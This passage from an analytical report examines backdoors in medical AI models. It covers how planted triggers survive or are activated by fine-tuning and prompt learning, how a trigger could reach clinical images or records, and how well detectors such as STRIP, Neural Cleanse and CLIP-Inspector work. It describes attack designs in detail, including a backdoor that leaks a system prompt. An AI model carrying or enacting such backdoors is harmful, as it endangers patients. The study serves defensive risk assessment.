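### What each kind of adaptation leaves untouched

Hospitals and vendors usually adapt a model to make it better at a local task, not to remove a backdoor, which requires different training. The four common adaptation methods change different parts of the model.

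| Method | What training changes | What stays as downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training a final layer | A new classifier that turns the image's vector into a diagnosis | The whole image encoder |
| Prompt learning | A few input vectors | Both encoders |
| Adding an adapter | Small added matrices | All original parameters, although the additions change the results the layers produce |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every parameter | Nothing for certain |

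With the first two methods, a backdoor in the image encoder still affects triggered images, because the encoder gives each one exactly the same vector as before and only the later comparison changes. However, a new classifier or prompt may assign that vector to a different class, so the attacker may still cause errors without choosing the diagnosis.

If the backdoor is in a prompt, replacing that prompt with one trained from scratch removes the backdoor, although BAPLe's trigger may still have some effect by itself.

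An adapter's additions could cancel the effect of a backdoor in the original parameters, but nothing in ordinary training specifically rewards this.

Full fine-tuning can change the infected parameters themselves. At each step, it updates the model according to

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{local}}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

where $D_{\text{local}}$ is the hospital's data and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If none of the local images contains the trigger, the sum includes no penalty for the hidden rule. Training can still erase the rule as a side effect, because the rule may depend on parameters that also process ordinary images. The outcome therefore depends on how the attacker built the backdoor and how far training moves those parameters.

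### A test on tissue slides

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that attacked MedCLIP, tested whether a backdoor could survive full fine-tuning on medical images. The researchers used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, and chose "no tumor" as the target class.

The attacker starts with a general-purpose image encoder and a small set of tissue images like those the victim will use. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder as the victim might, and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the encoder on the medical task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to suppress its response to the trigger before release.

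The victim in the experiment fine-tuned every layer on clean slides from three hospitals, and the researchers tested the fine-tuned model on slides from a fourth. They compared their attack with older ones, including Hibernated, FAB and Latent. All figures are percentages measured after fine-tuning.

| Encoder and attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Poison-then-Hide | 88.0 | 91.9 | 71.8 |
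| ResNet-50, Hibernated | 87.8 | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50, FAB | 85.8 | 87.8 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-50, Latent | 83.3 | 57.0 | 1.9 |
| DINOv2, Poison-then-Hide | 99.3 | 71.5 | 40.5 |

The flip rate is the most informative column. It is the share of tumour images that the model classified correctly without the trigger but as "no tumor" with it. The ordinary attack success rate is inflated here because it also counts images that show no tumour. For Latent, the attack success rate is 57%, but the flip rate is only 2%.

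Three of the four attacks on ResNet-50 still had a large effect after the victim retrained the whole model. The differences among those three are less certain, because the flip rate for Poison-then-Hide has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points over five runs, and the margins for the other two are wider.

The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the altered encoder. The attacker chose the trigger by testing it on models fine-tuned for the same task, so it might also fool a model fine-tuned from a clean encoder. The main results do not include a test on such a model. The same doubt applies to BAPLe's learned noise.

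The starting encoders were also general-purpose models, not medical foundation models such as PLIP, so the result applies most directly to a laboratory that downloads a general image encoder and trains it on slides. CLIP encoders were harder to attack than ResNet-50, possibly because fine-tuning changed their image vectors more. Many medical image-text models use the CLIP design.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues also found conditions in which their backdoor disappeared. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the flip rate was 45% after fine-tuning on similar photographs but 0.04% after fine-tuning on handwritten digits. The task was the same, so changing how the images looked was enough to remove the effect. The backdoor can also disappear if the victim's data include most of the images the attacker poisoned, correctly labeled. That could happen if the attacker and the victim used the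 same public collection.

Other backdoors survived fine-tuning even less well. The original Latent attack succeeded 99% of the time when the victim left some layers frozen, but 0% when the victim retrained every layer. On satellite photographs, fixed noise and wave patterns worked as triggers after the attacker's initial training, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

There is little evidence on whether the backdoor survives adapter training. In one non-medical test, on images of house numbers, the attack succeeded 55% of the time after the victim trained a LoRA adapter with 2.5% as many parameters as the model. The test was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

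### Persistence in language models

The best-known evidence on language models comes from Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" study. According to Goh and colleagues, backdoors that the researchers had planted survived three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, and training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. The study did not test the effect of training a model on a hospital's own notes or reports.

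*MetaBackdoor* (2026) tests a case closer to ordinary adaptation. The trigger is the length of the input, and the backdoor makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it. The researchers planted the backdoor using programming examples, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

The infected model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean starting model. If each model were tested on a separate set of articles, detecting that difference would take more than 700,000 articles per model. The backdoor had become less reliable, but normal testing would not have revealed it to the user.

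### Backdoors that adaptation switches on

An attacker who expects the victim to adapt a model can design the backdoor to work only after adaptation. Until then, the released model behaves normally even when the trigger is present, so even a test with the right trigger would find nothing.

*Watch your steps* (2025) showed that ordinary fine-tuning can activate a hidden backdoor in a small language model, Llama-3.2 1B. The backdoor was meant to insert an advertising phrase into answers whenever a keyword appeared in the question. Before fine-tuning, the phrase appeared in 0.1% of answers to questions with the keyword. After fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, it appeared in 49.2% of those answers, but in only 0.4% of answers to questions without the keyword. Fine-tuning on programming or mathematics data also activated the backdoor, so the attacker did not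 have to guess the exact subject of the victim's fine-tuning data.

Poison-then-Hide uses the same idea for images. On satellite photographs, its trigger succeeded 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. The first figure is weak evidence that the backdoor was well hidden, because before fine-tuning the encoder also classified only about 2% of ordinary photographs correctly, roughly what guessing among 45 classes would achieve. A victim couldn't have meaningfully tested the task at that stage, with or without the trigger.

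Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, designed a backdoor that prompt learning activates. They used visual prompts, which are trainable borders of pixels around an image, unlike the text prompts in BAPLe. The model stays frozen, and the victim trains the border on clean data. The attacker prepares for this by alternating between two steps: training a border as the victim would, and then training the model to respond to the trigger when that border is present. In simplified form, the two searches are

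$$\phi^{*} = \underset{\phi}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ell_{\text{prompt}}(\theta^{*}, \phi), \qquad \theta^{*} = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \ell_{\text{poison}}(\theta, \phi)$$

where $\phi$ is the border and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The attacker publishes only the model and discards the practice border.

On a standard set of everyday photographs, the trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time with an infected ResNet-50 after the victim had trained a border as a visual prompt, compared with 12.4% for a clean model treated the same way. The attack still worked with a different kind of visual prompt. The experiments included no medical images, and the researchers left CLIP for future work.

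The evidence that the trigger does nothing before adaptation has a flaw. Yang, Wen and colleagues report that the clean and infected ResNet-50 models both misclassified 24.16% of triggered images in the original task. But the infected model misclassified about 28% of ordinary images, so the trigger would have had to make it more accurate. One of these figures may be a mistake, but the finding that the trigger almost never produced the target class before adaptation does not depend on either.

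On the everyday photographs, the infected model reached 91% accuracy after prompt learning, while the clean model reached only 52%, because the attacker had already trained the infected model on similar images. A hospital that followed the usual advice to test before adopting, and chose between two such models by local accuracy, would pick the infected one.

On the original task, by contrast, the infected model's accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. A user without a clean copy could detect that drop by comparing the model's score on a public test set with the score its developer published. The public set has 50,000 images, and about 1,800 per model would be enough to detect a difference of that size, even if the two models were tested on different images.

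According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, security researchers have no record of the BadBone attack in deployed systems. The attack works only if the victim uses prompt learning and follows the provider's instructions for matching the model's original classes to the new ones.

### How well the health care reviews support their claims

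Abtahi and colleagues write that backdoors in medical foundation models persist when hospitals fine-tune the models. For the supply-chain scenario D1, they cite a paper on continual learning, in which a model learns tasks one after another. For medical imaging, they cite Carlini and Terzis's paper on poisoning contrastive learning, the kind of training that CLIP uses. Both papers are relevant to whether a backdoor can last, but neither is a study of hospitals fine-tuning a medical model.

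Their claim about adapters has weaker support. They write that LoRA creates compact representations that resist overwriting, but the nearby reference is the paper that introduced LoRA, which presents an efficient way to train language models and does not test backdoors.

Scenario D1 also relies on evidence from a different kind of attacker. The scenario's attacker poisons a vendor's training data, but Abtahi and colleagues support their claim that the backdoor would persist by citing backdoors engineered to survive fine-tuning. Poison-then-Hide needed control over the encoder's training, a specially optimized trigger and images from the victim's task. Someone who could only add training examples would have far less control. Fine-tuning largely erased the fixed triggers, which suggests that a simpler backdoor might not last.

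Goh and colleagues make a narrower claim, concluding from the Anthropic study that a health system that applies standard safety fine-tuning to an infected model "has no guarantee" of removing the problem. The evidence supports this for language models, and the experiments on tissue slides support a similar warning for image encoders. Neither result shows how likely a backdoor in a real medical release is to survive a particular hospital's fine-tuning.

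## What clinical conditions would let a trigger reach the model and harm a patient?

A backdoor can harm a patient only if a hospital adopts the infected version of a model, uses it for a task the backdoor affects, and gives it an input whose trigger has survived processing. The output must then change in a way that matters for the patient's care, and the harm occurs only if no person or second system corrects it in time.

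For a hospital that already uses the infected version on a relevant task, the expected number of uncorrected errors is

$$H = N\,t\,s\,a\,u$$

where $N$ is the number of patients with the disease whose inputs the model reads, $t$ is the share of those inputs that contain the trigger, and $s$ is the share of triggers that survive processing. Of the surviving triggers, a share $a$ turns a right answer into a wrong one, and nobody corrects a share $u$ of those wrong answers.

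As an invented example, suppose the model reads 5,000 such inputs and 1% contain the trigger. If 80% of the triggers survive, 60% of those change the answer and staff miss a quarter of the errors, then the 50 triggered inputs lead to 24 wrong answers, 6 of which go uncorrected. The attack success rates in the earlier sections are mostly estimates of $a$ alone, and the other factors depend on the hospital. Raising one factor can also lower another, since a larger patch survives processing better but is easier for a radiologist to notice.

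### Why hospitals run open-weight models themselves

Privacy is a major reason for hospitals to run open models on their own computers. Using a commercial model such as ChatGPT means sending patient data to the provider's computers, outside the hospital. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) explains that hospitals in many countries therefore do not allow outside language models to process clinical data.

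Hospitals could remove identifying details first, but this is complicated. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, say Chinese hospitals prefer to run models locally because of this difficulty and government policy. They looked at China's 20 top-ranked hospitals and at ten hospitals from other levels of the hospital system that were early adopters of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model. Fourteen of the top 20 ran models on their own machines, and the other six had not disclosed a method. All ten early adopters ran DeepSeek-R1 locally.

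Open-weight models save licence fees, but the hardware is expensive. Lv and colleagues estimate that the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, costs at least 2 million yuan a year to run, compared with 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for a version with 32 billion. Eight of the ten early adopters chose a smaller version. Nowak and colleagues fitted the full model onto a single server at University Hospital Bonn by storing its parameters at lower precision.

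A shortage of labelled data also pushes hospitals toward released models. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a tool that predicts from a tissue slide whether a lung tumour has an EGFR mutation, which helps determine treatment. The team started from an open-source pathology model and still used 5,174 slides to fine-tune it. Few hospitals could collect enough slides to train such a model from scratch.

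### Where hospitals already use them

After a one-week pilot with 22 radiologists in July 2025, the Bonn system became an official service and is now in routine use at a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. It helps with tasks such as correcting and translating reports, but the hospital does not allow it to make clinical decisions on its own.

The Bonn team put much of its security effort into keeping patient data inside the hospital. It blocked internet connections and tested the blocks automatically. These measures would limit a backdoor that tried to send records to an attacker, but they would not stop one that changed a diagnosis, because the trigger would arrive in the patient's data and the wrong answer would go to the patient's doctor.

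Chinese hospitals have announced more ambitious uses. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of the country's top 100 hospitals and found 58 DeepSeek deployments in 48 of them by June 2025. The hospitals intended 35 of the deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medication. Only 21 announcements clearly mentioned testing before deployment, and none described the test in detail. The hospitals' own announcements are good evidence of adoption but weak evidence of how often doctors rely on the model.

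EAGLE had not reached routine care. Campanella and colleagues ran it in a silent trial, in which the model analysed new patients' slides in real time alongside the normal tests. They planned to use the results to seek regulatory approval. Abtahi and colleagues say regulators rarely require tests against deliberate attacks, so the approval process might not expose a backdoor. None of these examples is an approved diagnostic device built on an open-weight model, so they do not show how common such devices are.

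The models reported in clinical use are mostly different from those that researchers have successfully attacked. Hospitals have announced that they use DeepSeek, while the most detailed medical attacks targeted MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet. EAGLE comes closest to an overlap because its developers fine-tuned an open image model on tissue slides, as the victim did in the Poison-then-Hide experiment.

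The infected version must also be used for the task the backdoor targets. A backdoor that hides pneumonia has no effect on a model that only books appointments, and 28 of the 58 Chinese deployments included appointment booking among their uses.

### How a trigger could enter an image or a record

An insider or intruder could alter scans in the imaging archive, which stores them and sends them to doctors and software. A trigger made of faint noise would normally require this access because someone has to change the image file. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts among the people who can add data as part of their jobs. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an insider uses the archive to poison training images. Adding a trigger to a patient's scan requires different access, because the insider must change the image before it reaches the model.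 If the software analyses each scan on arrival, later edits to the archive won't affect that analysis.

Adding a visible mark to an image might not require access to the archive. Someone in the examination room could place an object in the picture, as radiographers do with side markers. Other staff would have little reason to question the object unless it looked unfamiliar.

Text is easier for attackers to reach because many people contribute to a patient's record. Goh and colleagues warn that attackers could hide instructions for a language model in notes or documents that a hospital imports from elsewhere, and a trigger phrase could arrive in the same way. A patient might also say the trigger aloud. In the hypothetical scheme with fake patients, Abtahi and colleagues point out that an AI scribe that turns a consultation into notes would transcribe whatever the patient had rehearsed. Natural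 phrases would work best, because a meaningless string of letters, such as the BadCLM trigger, would be hard to slip into a conversation and would look odd in a note.

Some triggers could occur without anyone adding them. Jin and colleagues show patch-like marks in unaltered endoscopy images and chest X-rays, but they do not count how often such marks appear. An attacker using a natural mark would have to choose between causing more errors and staying hidden. At a hospital that takes 1,000 X-rays a week, a mark found on one image in 100 would appear about 520 times a year, but a test on 1,000 past images would include about ten with the mark. The one-in-10,000 mark from the previous section would probably escape that test, but it would appear only about five times a year, and some of those patients would be healthy.

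Scanners also leave their own traces in images. Campanella and colleagues scanned the same 224 slides on three machines and compared EAGLE's scores. The correlations between pairs of machines ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, so differences between scanners can affect a model's output even without an attack. A backdoor could in principle respond to one scanner's traces, but it would then affect every patient scanned on that machine, and a hospital that tested the model on its own images would probably notice.

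### Missing values as a trigger

Gaps in a patient's record can also act as a trigger. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on models that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, using MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care records mentioned earlier. The models receive 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, for each of the first 48 hours, in a table of 816 cells. On average, 57% of the cells in such records are empty because staff do not measure everything every hour.

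The software fills each gap with the most recent value or, if there is none, a standard one. It also records which values are real. For measurement $v$ at hour $h$, the model receives the pair

$$\big(m_{hv}\,x_{hv} + (1-m_{hv})\,\hat{x}_{hv},\;\; m_{hv}\big)$$

where $x_{hv}$ is the measured value, $\hat{x}_{hv}$ is the filled-in value, and $m_{hv}$ is 1 if staff took the measurement and 0 if they did not. The table of all the $m_{hv}$ is called the mask. It helps an honest model because the decision to measure something can itself indicate how ill the patient is.

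Joe and colleagues used one particular mask as the trigger. They deleted and filled in values in the training records until each record matched the mask, then reversed its label. A random mask would look unnatural, so they trained a second neural network on real masks to generate realistic ones.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time on the simplest of the four models when 0.4% of the training records carried the trigger. An earlier attack that slightly changed the measured values needed 3%. Joe and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a model that perfectly identifies the patients who die and was about 0.115 for guessing in this test. The attack lowered this score by only 0.01 on average for ordinary records, but by up to 0.45 for triggered ones.

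They also tried to limit the harm to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. At first the trigger affected lighter patients as well. Adding lighter patients' records that had the trigger but correct labels made the attack more selective. But when the aim was to hide likely deaths, only two of the four models did worse than guessing on the heavier patients.

Missing values are common, but this trigger would hardly ever occur by chance, because it is a pattern across all 816 cells. Someone would have to edit the record before it reached the model, possibly deleting real measurements or inventing new ones. The attack would also be much weaker, and might fail, if the developer did not give the model the mask. The models in the study were small and trained for this one task, so the results do not show that a foundation model for health records would have the same weakness.

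### Would the trigger survive processing?

Faint noise may not survive if someone adds it to the original scan. Hospital X-rays are often much larger than the images a model accepts, so the software has to shrink them, commonly by averaging neighbouring pixels. If the noise in each pixel is unrelated to the noise in its neighbours and has a typical size of $\sigma$, shrinking the image by a factor $k$ in each direction leaves noise of about

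$$\sigma_{\text{small}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{k}$$

because each new pixel averages $k^2$ old ones. An image shrunk from 2,240 to 224 pixels across has $k = 10$. Noise at BAPLe's limit of 8 brightness steps would fall to about 0.8, less than the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

This calculation is a worst case for the attacker. If the noise changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, averaging removes much less of it. The Fourier trigger in Jin and colleagues' attack changes the shading gradually across the image, so shrinking should affect it less. Adding noise after the image is resized would avoid this averaging, but the intruder would need access to the software that runs the model, not just the archive.

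Common compression methods also discard fine detail before broad shading. Software may adjust brightness and contrast before a scan reaches the model, which could weaken a trigger that depends on exact pixel values.

Patches are more robust. Jin and colleagues' patch covered about 2% of the image, and shrinking the image wouldn't change that share, but cropping could remove the patch, especially if it were near an edge. Copying a note leaves a text trigger unchanged, but the trigger could disappear if another program summarizes or translates the note before it reaches the model.

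### What happens to a wrong answer

The harm depends on how the hospital uses the output. The table covers a model that wrongly labels a scan "normal".

| Use of the model | Immediate effect | Who or what could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the worklist | An urgent scan moves to the back of the queue | The radiologist who eventually reads it |
| Drafting a report | The doctor sees a draft that leaves out the disease | The doctor who signs the report |
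| Acting without review | The system cancels a test or closes the case | A later test, or nobody |

When the model only sorts the worklist, the main harm is delay. If a radiologist reads 20 scans an hour, moving a scan from the front of a 60-scan queue to the back delays its reading by three hours. This matters little for a slow-growing tumour but could be fatal for a patient who is bleeding.

A draft is more dangerous if the doctor trusts it. In the Bonn pilot, 3 of the 16 doctors who used the model to write conclusions from findings reported at least one critical error, meaning one that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. None of those who used it for translation reported any. The survey includes only errors the doctors caught, so the number they missed is unknown.

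EAGLE is an example of a model whose scores a laboratory might act on without review. Campanella and colleagues propose a workflow in which the laboratory could skip a rapid genetic test when the score is very low or very high, which would reduce the number of these tests by up to 43%. A trigger that pushed a patient's score low enough would cancel the test that might have exposed the error. Full genetic sequencing could still find the mutation two to three weeks later, but some samples contain too little tissue for it. This failure is hypothetical, since the trial did not involve an attack.

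A backdoor would be harder to detect in text that no one reviews. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) used an open-weight language model to convert old reports into a standard format. Doctors found content that the original did not support in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. At a rate of 1%, an archive of a million reports would contain 10,000 such errors, and a few hundred more from a backdoor would be hard to spot.

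### Do clinicians catch wrong answers?

Clinicians catch some of a model's wrong answers, but how many they catch varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one of the most pessimistic results, from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

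The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the readers would come to trust the system. A backdoored model would build trust the same way, by doing well on ordinary cases. But 12 of the next 40 suggestions were wrong, which is a high error rate for a working product, and readers in an experiment may behave differently from doctors responsible for real patients. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

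*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports much better results from a trial of an AI system for lung pathology. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help, and only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. If all 12 were among those 120, about one wrong prediction in ten caused such harm. However, these were the model's natural mistakes, which may be easier to recognize than errors an attacker has chosen.

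Inexperienced readers seem to be at greatest risk. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system reduced the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers did not change. Each group made only 30 ratings, and the AI's errors were false alarms rather than missed disease. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

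Some outputs are also harder to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its answer is difficult to verify, and that adding explanations does not reliably help. A radiologist can compare a report with the X-ray, but a doctor has no such simple way to check a predicted risk of death or a gene mutation inferred from a slide.

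Doctors can also be more sceptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from an AI system or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (81% versus 85%) because the system raised too many false alarms.

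A second AI system could act as a check, but only if it is independent, because two products built on the same backdoored checkpoint could make the same mistake. Some BAPLe attacks also worked on a second model. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from several vendors and sending disagreements to clinicians, though they have not tested the idea in health care.

A second system that sees the first model's answer may adopt it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave AI agents false findings after they had given their own reading of an image. The agents' responses depended partly on who had supposedly supplied the findings. A safer design would have the second system analyse the image before it receives any other findings.

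### Why not alter the scan directly?

Someone who can alter a scan or a record could often harm the patient without a backdoor. They could paint over a tumour, swap two patients' images or delete an allergy. Such changes work whatever model the hospital uses, and they can deceive the doctor as well as the software. A trigger, by contrast, leaves the tumour in the image, where a radiologist may still find it. An attacker who wants to fool only the software may not need a backdoored model either. The noise pattern described earlier disrupted clean pathology models, and Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which hidden instructions made models much worse at detecting malignant lesions.

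A backdoor seems to add little for an attacker who controls the imaging archive and wants to harm one patient. It is more useful to someone with less access. For example, a patient who can add a sentence to a form but cannot delete a test result could include a trigger phrase that might make the model ignore that result. The backdoor adds less if the model also obeys instructions hidden in the text, because the patient could then get the same effect from a model without a backdoor.

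One release could also reach many hospitals, but this scale helps an attacker only when triggers occur without anyone adding them, as natural marks or common phrases. If someone has to add the trigger to each scan, the attacker still needs access at every hospital and gains little over direct tampering.

A backdoor is also easier to deny than erasing a tumour from an image, which is clear evidence of tampering if anyone finds the original. The small mark that triggers a backdoor looks harmless, and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Abtahi and colleagues add that errors concentrated in one group of patients could pass for a known disparity. Such disparities can occur without an attacker. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* found that EAGLE was less accurate for Asian patients and for samples from the lining of the lung.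 The attack would be harder to deny if investigators noticed the same mark in every missed case. A hospital might also withdraw a model that seemed biased, which would end the attack even if nobody discovered the cause.

Unlike direct tampering, a natural trigger doesn't require access to a hospital's systems. The attacker only has to publish the model, but can't control who is harmed or when. A rare mark that escapes testing might appear five times a year at one hospital and about 500 times a year across a hundred similar hospitals, and only some of those patients would have the disease that the backdoor hides.

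## Can an adopter detect or repair an infected model?

An adopter can detect or repair some infected models under laboratory conditions, but no published method works reliably across medical foundation models. Researchers have tested most detectors only on everyday images or general text. Some check each case as it arrives, some examine the whole model before use, and others look at the model's internal activity.

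### Checking each case

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, checks an image by blending it with other images. The software lays the suspect image over $N$ clean ones, runs the model on every blend and measures how uncertain the answers are:

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} q_i(x_n)\,\log_2 q_i(x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th blend and $q_i(x_n)$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$. With two classes, a 50:50 prediction contributes 1 to the average and a 99:1 prediction only 0.08. Blending usually lowers a model's confidence, but when an image contains a strong trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class with high confidence. STRIP therefore flags images with unusually low $H$.

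STRIP needs only the model's probabilities and some clean images, so a hospital could use it on a product whose parameters it can't inspect. But it runs the model many times per case, and it can't check a model before adoption, because it detects a backdoor only when a triggered image arrives. Jin and colleagues describe STRIP but did not test it on their infected MedCLIP. It may work poorly on X-rays, because two blended chest X-rays still look much like a chest X-ray, so even a clean model might give a confident prediction.

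Language models need a different check because they write text. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors the probability of each token as the model writes it. In ordinary text, the probability drops wherever several continuations would make sense. An infected model tends to write the attacker's whole sentence with near certainty because training repeated it so often. If 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the sentence and training makes three passes, the model processes it 3,000 times, compared with three times for each ordinary example.

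ConfGuard raises an alarm when a long run of tokens each have a probability close to 1. It adds almost no delay, and in most tests on three general-purpose models it caught nearly every triggered answer with few false alarms. Those tests used general questions and chat. False alarms could be more common in radiology reports, which contain many stock sentences that a clean model might also write with near certainty. The method also relies on the backdoor producing a fairly long, fixed output, such as the added prescription in the X-ray experiment, rather than changing a single word.

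### Checking the whole model

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself. For each class $c$, it searches for the smallest change that turns clean images of every kind into that class:

$$\min_{m,\,r}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x\odot(1-m) + r\odot m),\, c\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ marks the pixels to replace, $r$ is the replacement pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies images pixel by pixel. The first term rewards masks that produce class $c$, and the second penalizes large masks. In a clean model, forcing a wrong class should require changing much of the image. In an infected model, changing a patch about the size of the trigger may be enough to force the target class, so Neural Cleanse flags any class with an unusually small mask. The method needs the model's parameters and a small set of clean images.

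The last step does not work well for yes-or-no diagnoses. It compares each mask's size with the median for all classes, but with only two classes both masks are equally far from the median, so neither can stand out. COVIDX and RSNA, two of the chest X-ray datasets in the medical attack studies, have only two classes.

To use MNTD, a defender trains many clean models and many infected ones, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but does need enough data and computing power to train these models, and the backdoors planted in them must resemble the attacker's. Training hundreds of foundation models would be far too expensive for a hospital, so in practice the models have to be small classifiers built on top of a single foundation model.

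### The tests on infected MedCLIP

Jin and colleagues tried three defences against their strongest patch attack, using the ResNet version of MedCLIP and the COVIDX images. In the first, they warped, shifted or rotated each image before classifying it, in the hope of disrupting the trigger. The attack success rate fell only from 0.998 to 0.981.

They then adapted MNTD, training its detector on 100 pairs of simple classifiers built on the original image encoder. Each pair had one clean and one infected classifier. They tested the detector on 20 pairs built on the clean and infected encoders. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

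This is a hard test of MNTD, because the backdoors in its training examples were in the small classifiers, while the test backdoor was in the encoder. The test also used only 40 classifiers, so the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 80%, and all the infected classifiers shared a single encoder. Jin and colleagues do not say how many of the errors were missed backdoors rather than false alarms.

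The third defence, PatchGuard, masks suspicious parts of the image's internal representation and can sometimes prove that no patch up to a certain size would change the model's answer. On infected MedCLIP, its certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with such a proof, was 8.5%. After masking, the model classified only 36.9% of clean images correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

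PatchGuard is designed for networks in which each internal value depends on a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few values. In a standard ResNet, many values depend on most of the image. The defence also ruined performance on clean images, so the result is good evidence that PatchGuard doesn't suit this version of MedCLIP but shows little about the backdoor.

### How likely is a flagged model to be infected?

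Even a fairly accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when infected models are rare. If a share $\pi$ of models is infected, and the scanner flags a share $s$ of infected models and a share $a$ of clean ones, the probability that a flagged model is infected is

$$P(\text{infected}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is infected and that the scanner is right 67% of the time for both infected and clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 67 of the 100 infected ones and 32,967 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 0.2% of the flagged models would be infected. A clean result would lower the probability of infection only from 0.1% to about 0.05%.

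The table repeats the calculation for other values. The infection rates are invented, because nobody has measured how many released medical models carry a backdoor.

| Scanner is right, in both directions | 1 in 1,000 models infected | 1 in 10 models infected |
|---|---|---|
| 67% of the time | 0.2% of flagged models are infected | 18% |
| 94% of the time | 1.5% | 64% |
| 99.9% of the time | 50% | 99% |

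A scanner is therefore more useful when a hospital already has reason to suspect a model, such as an unknown publisher or a cluster of similar errors, than for screening every model on a public platform. The false alarm rate matters most for screening, and measuring it requires many clean models.

### Newer scanners

Several scanners from late 2025 and 2026 do much better than Neural Cleanse, but their developers did not test them on medical models. The most relevant to BAPLe is *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026). Much like the hospital in the BAPLe scenario, the organisation in this paper sends data to an outside firm and gets back a version of CLIP with learned prompts. The backdoor is in a small added network that adjusts the prompt to each image, while the image and text encoders stay clean.

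Older scanners miss such backdoors. Some look for a small patch, but the trigger may be faint noise across the whole image. Others look for abnormal image vectors, but the added network changes the phrases' vectors and leaves the triggered image's vector almost unchanged.

CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint noise pattern $\delta$ for each candidate class $c$. It uses about 1,000 unlabelled images that have nothing to do with the classes, and solves

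$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\,l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c'\neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the phrase for class $c$. The search tries to raise the candidate class above its strongest competitor for every image. If this is much easier for one class than for the others, and the resulting noise works on images not used in the search, the scanner flags the model and names that class as the target.

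It judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Its AUROC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which did no better than guessing. However, the study used ten datasets and four attacks, which suggests that 40 models were infected and only 10 were clean. If so, calling every model infected would be right 80% of the time. Even if none of the ten clean models raised a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could be above 20%, which is far too high for routine screening.

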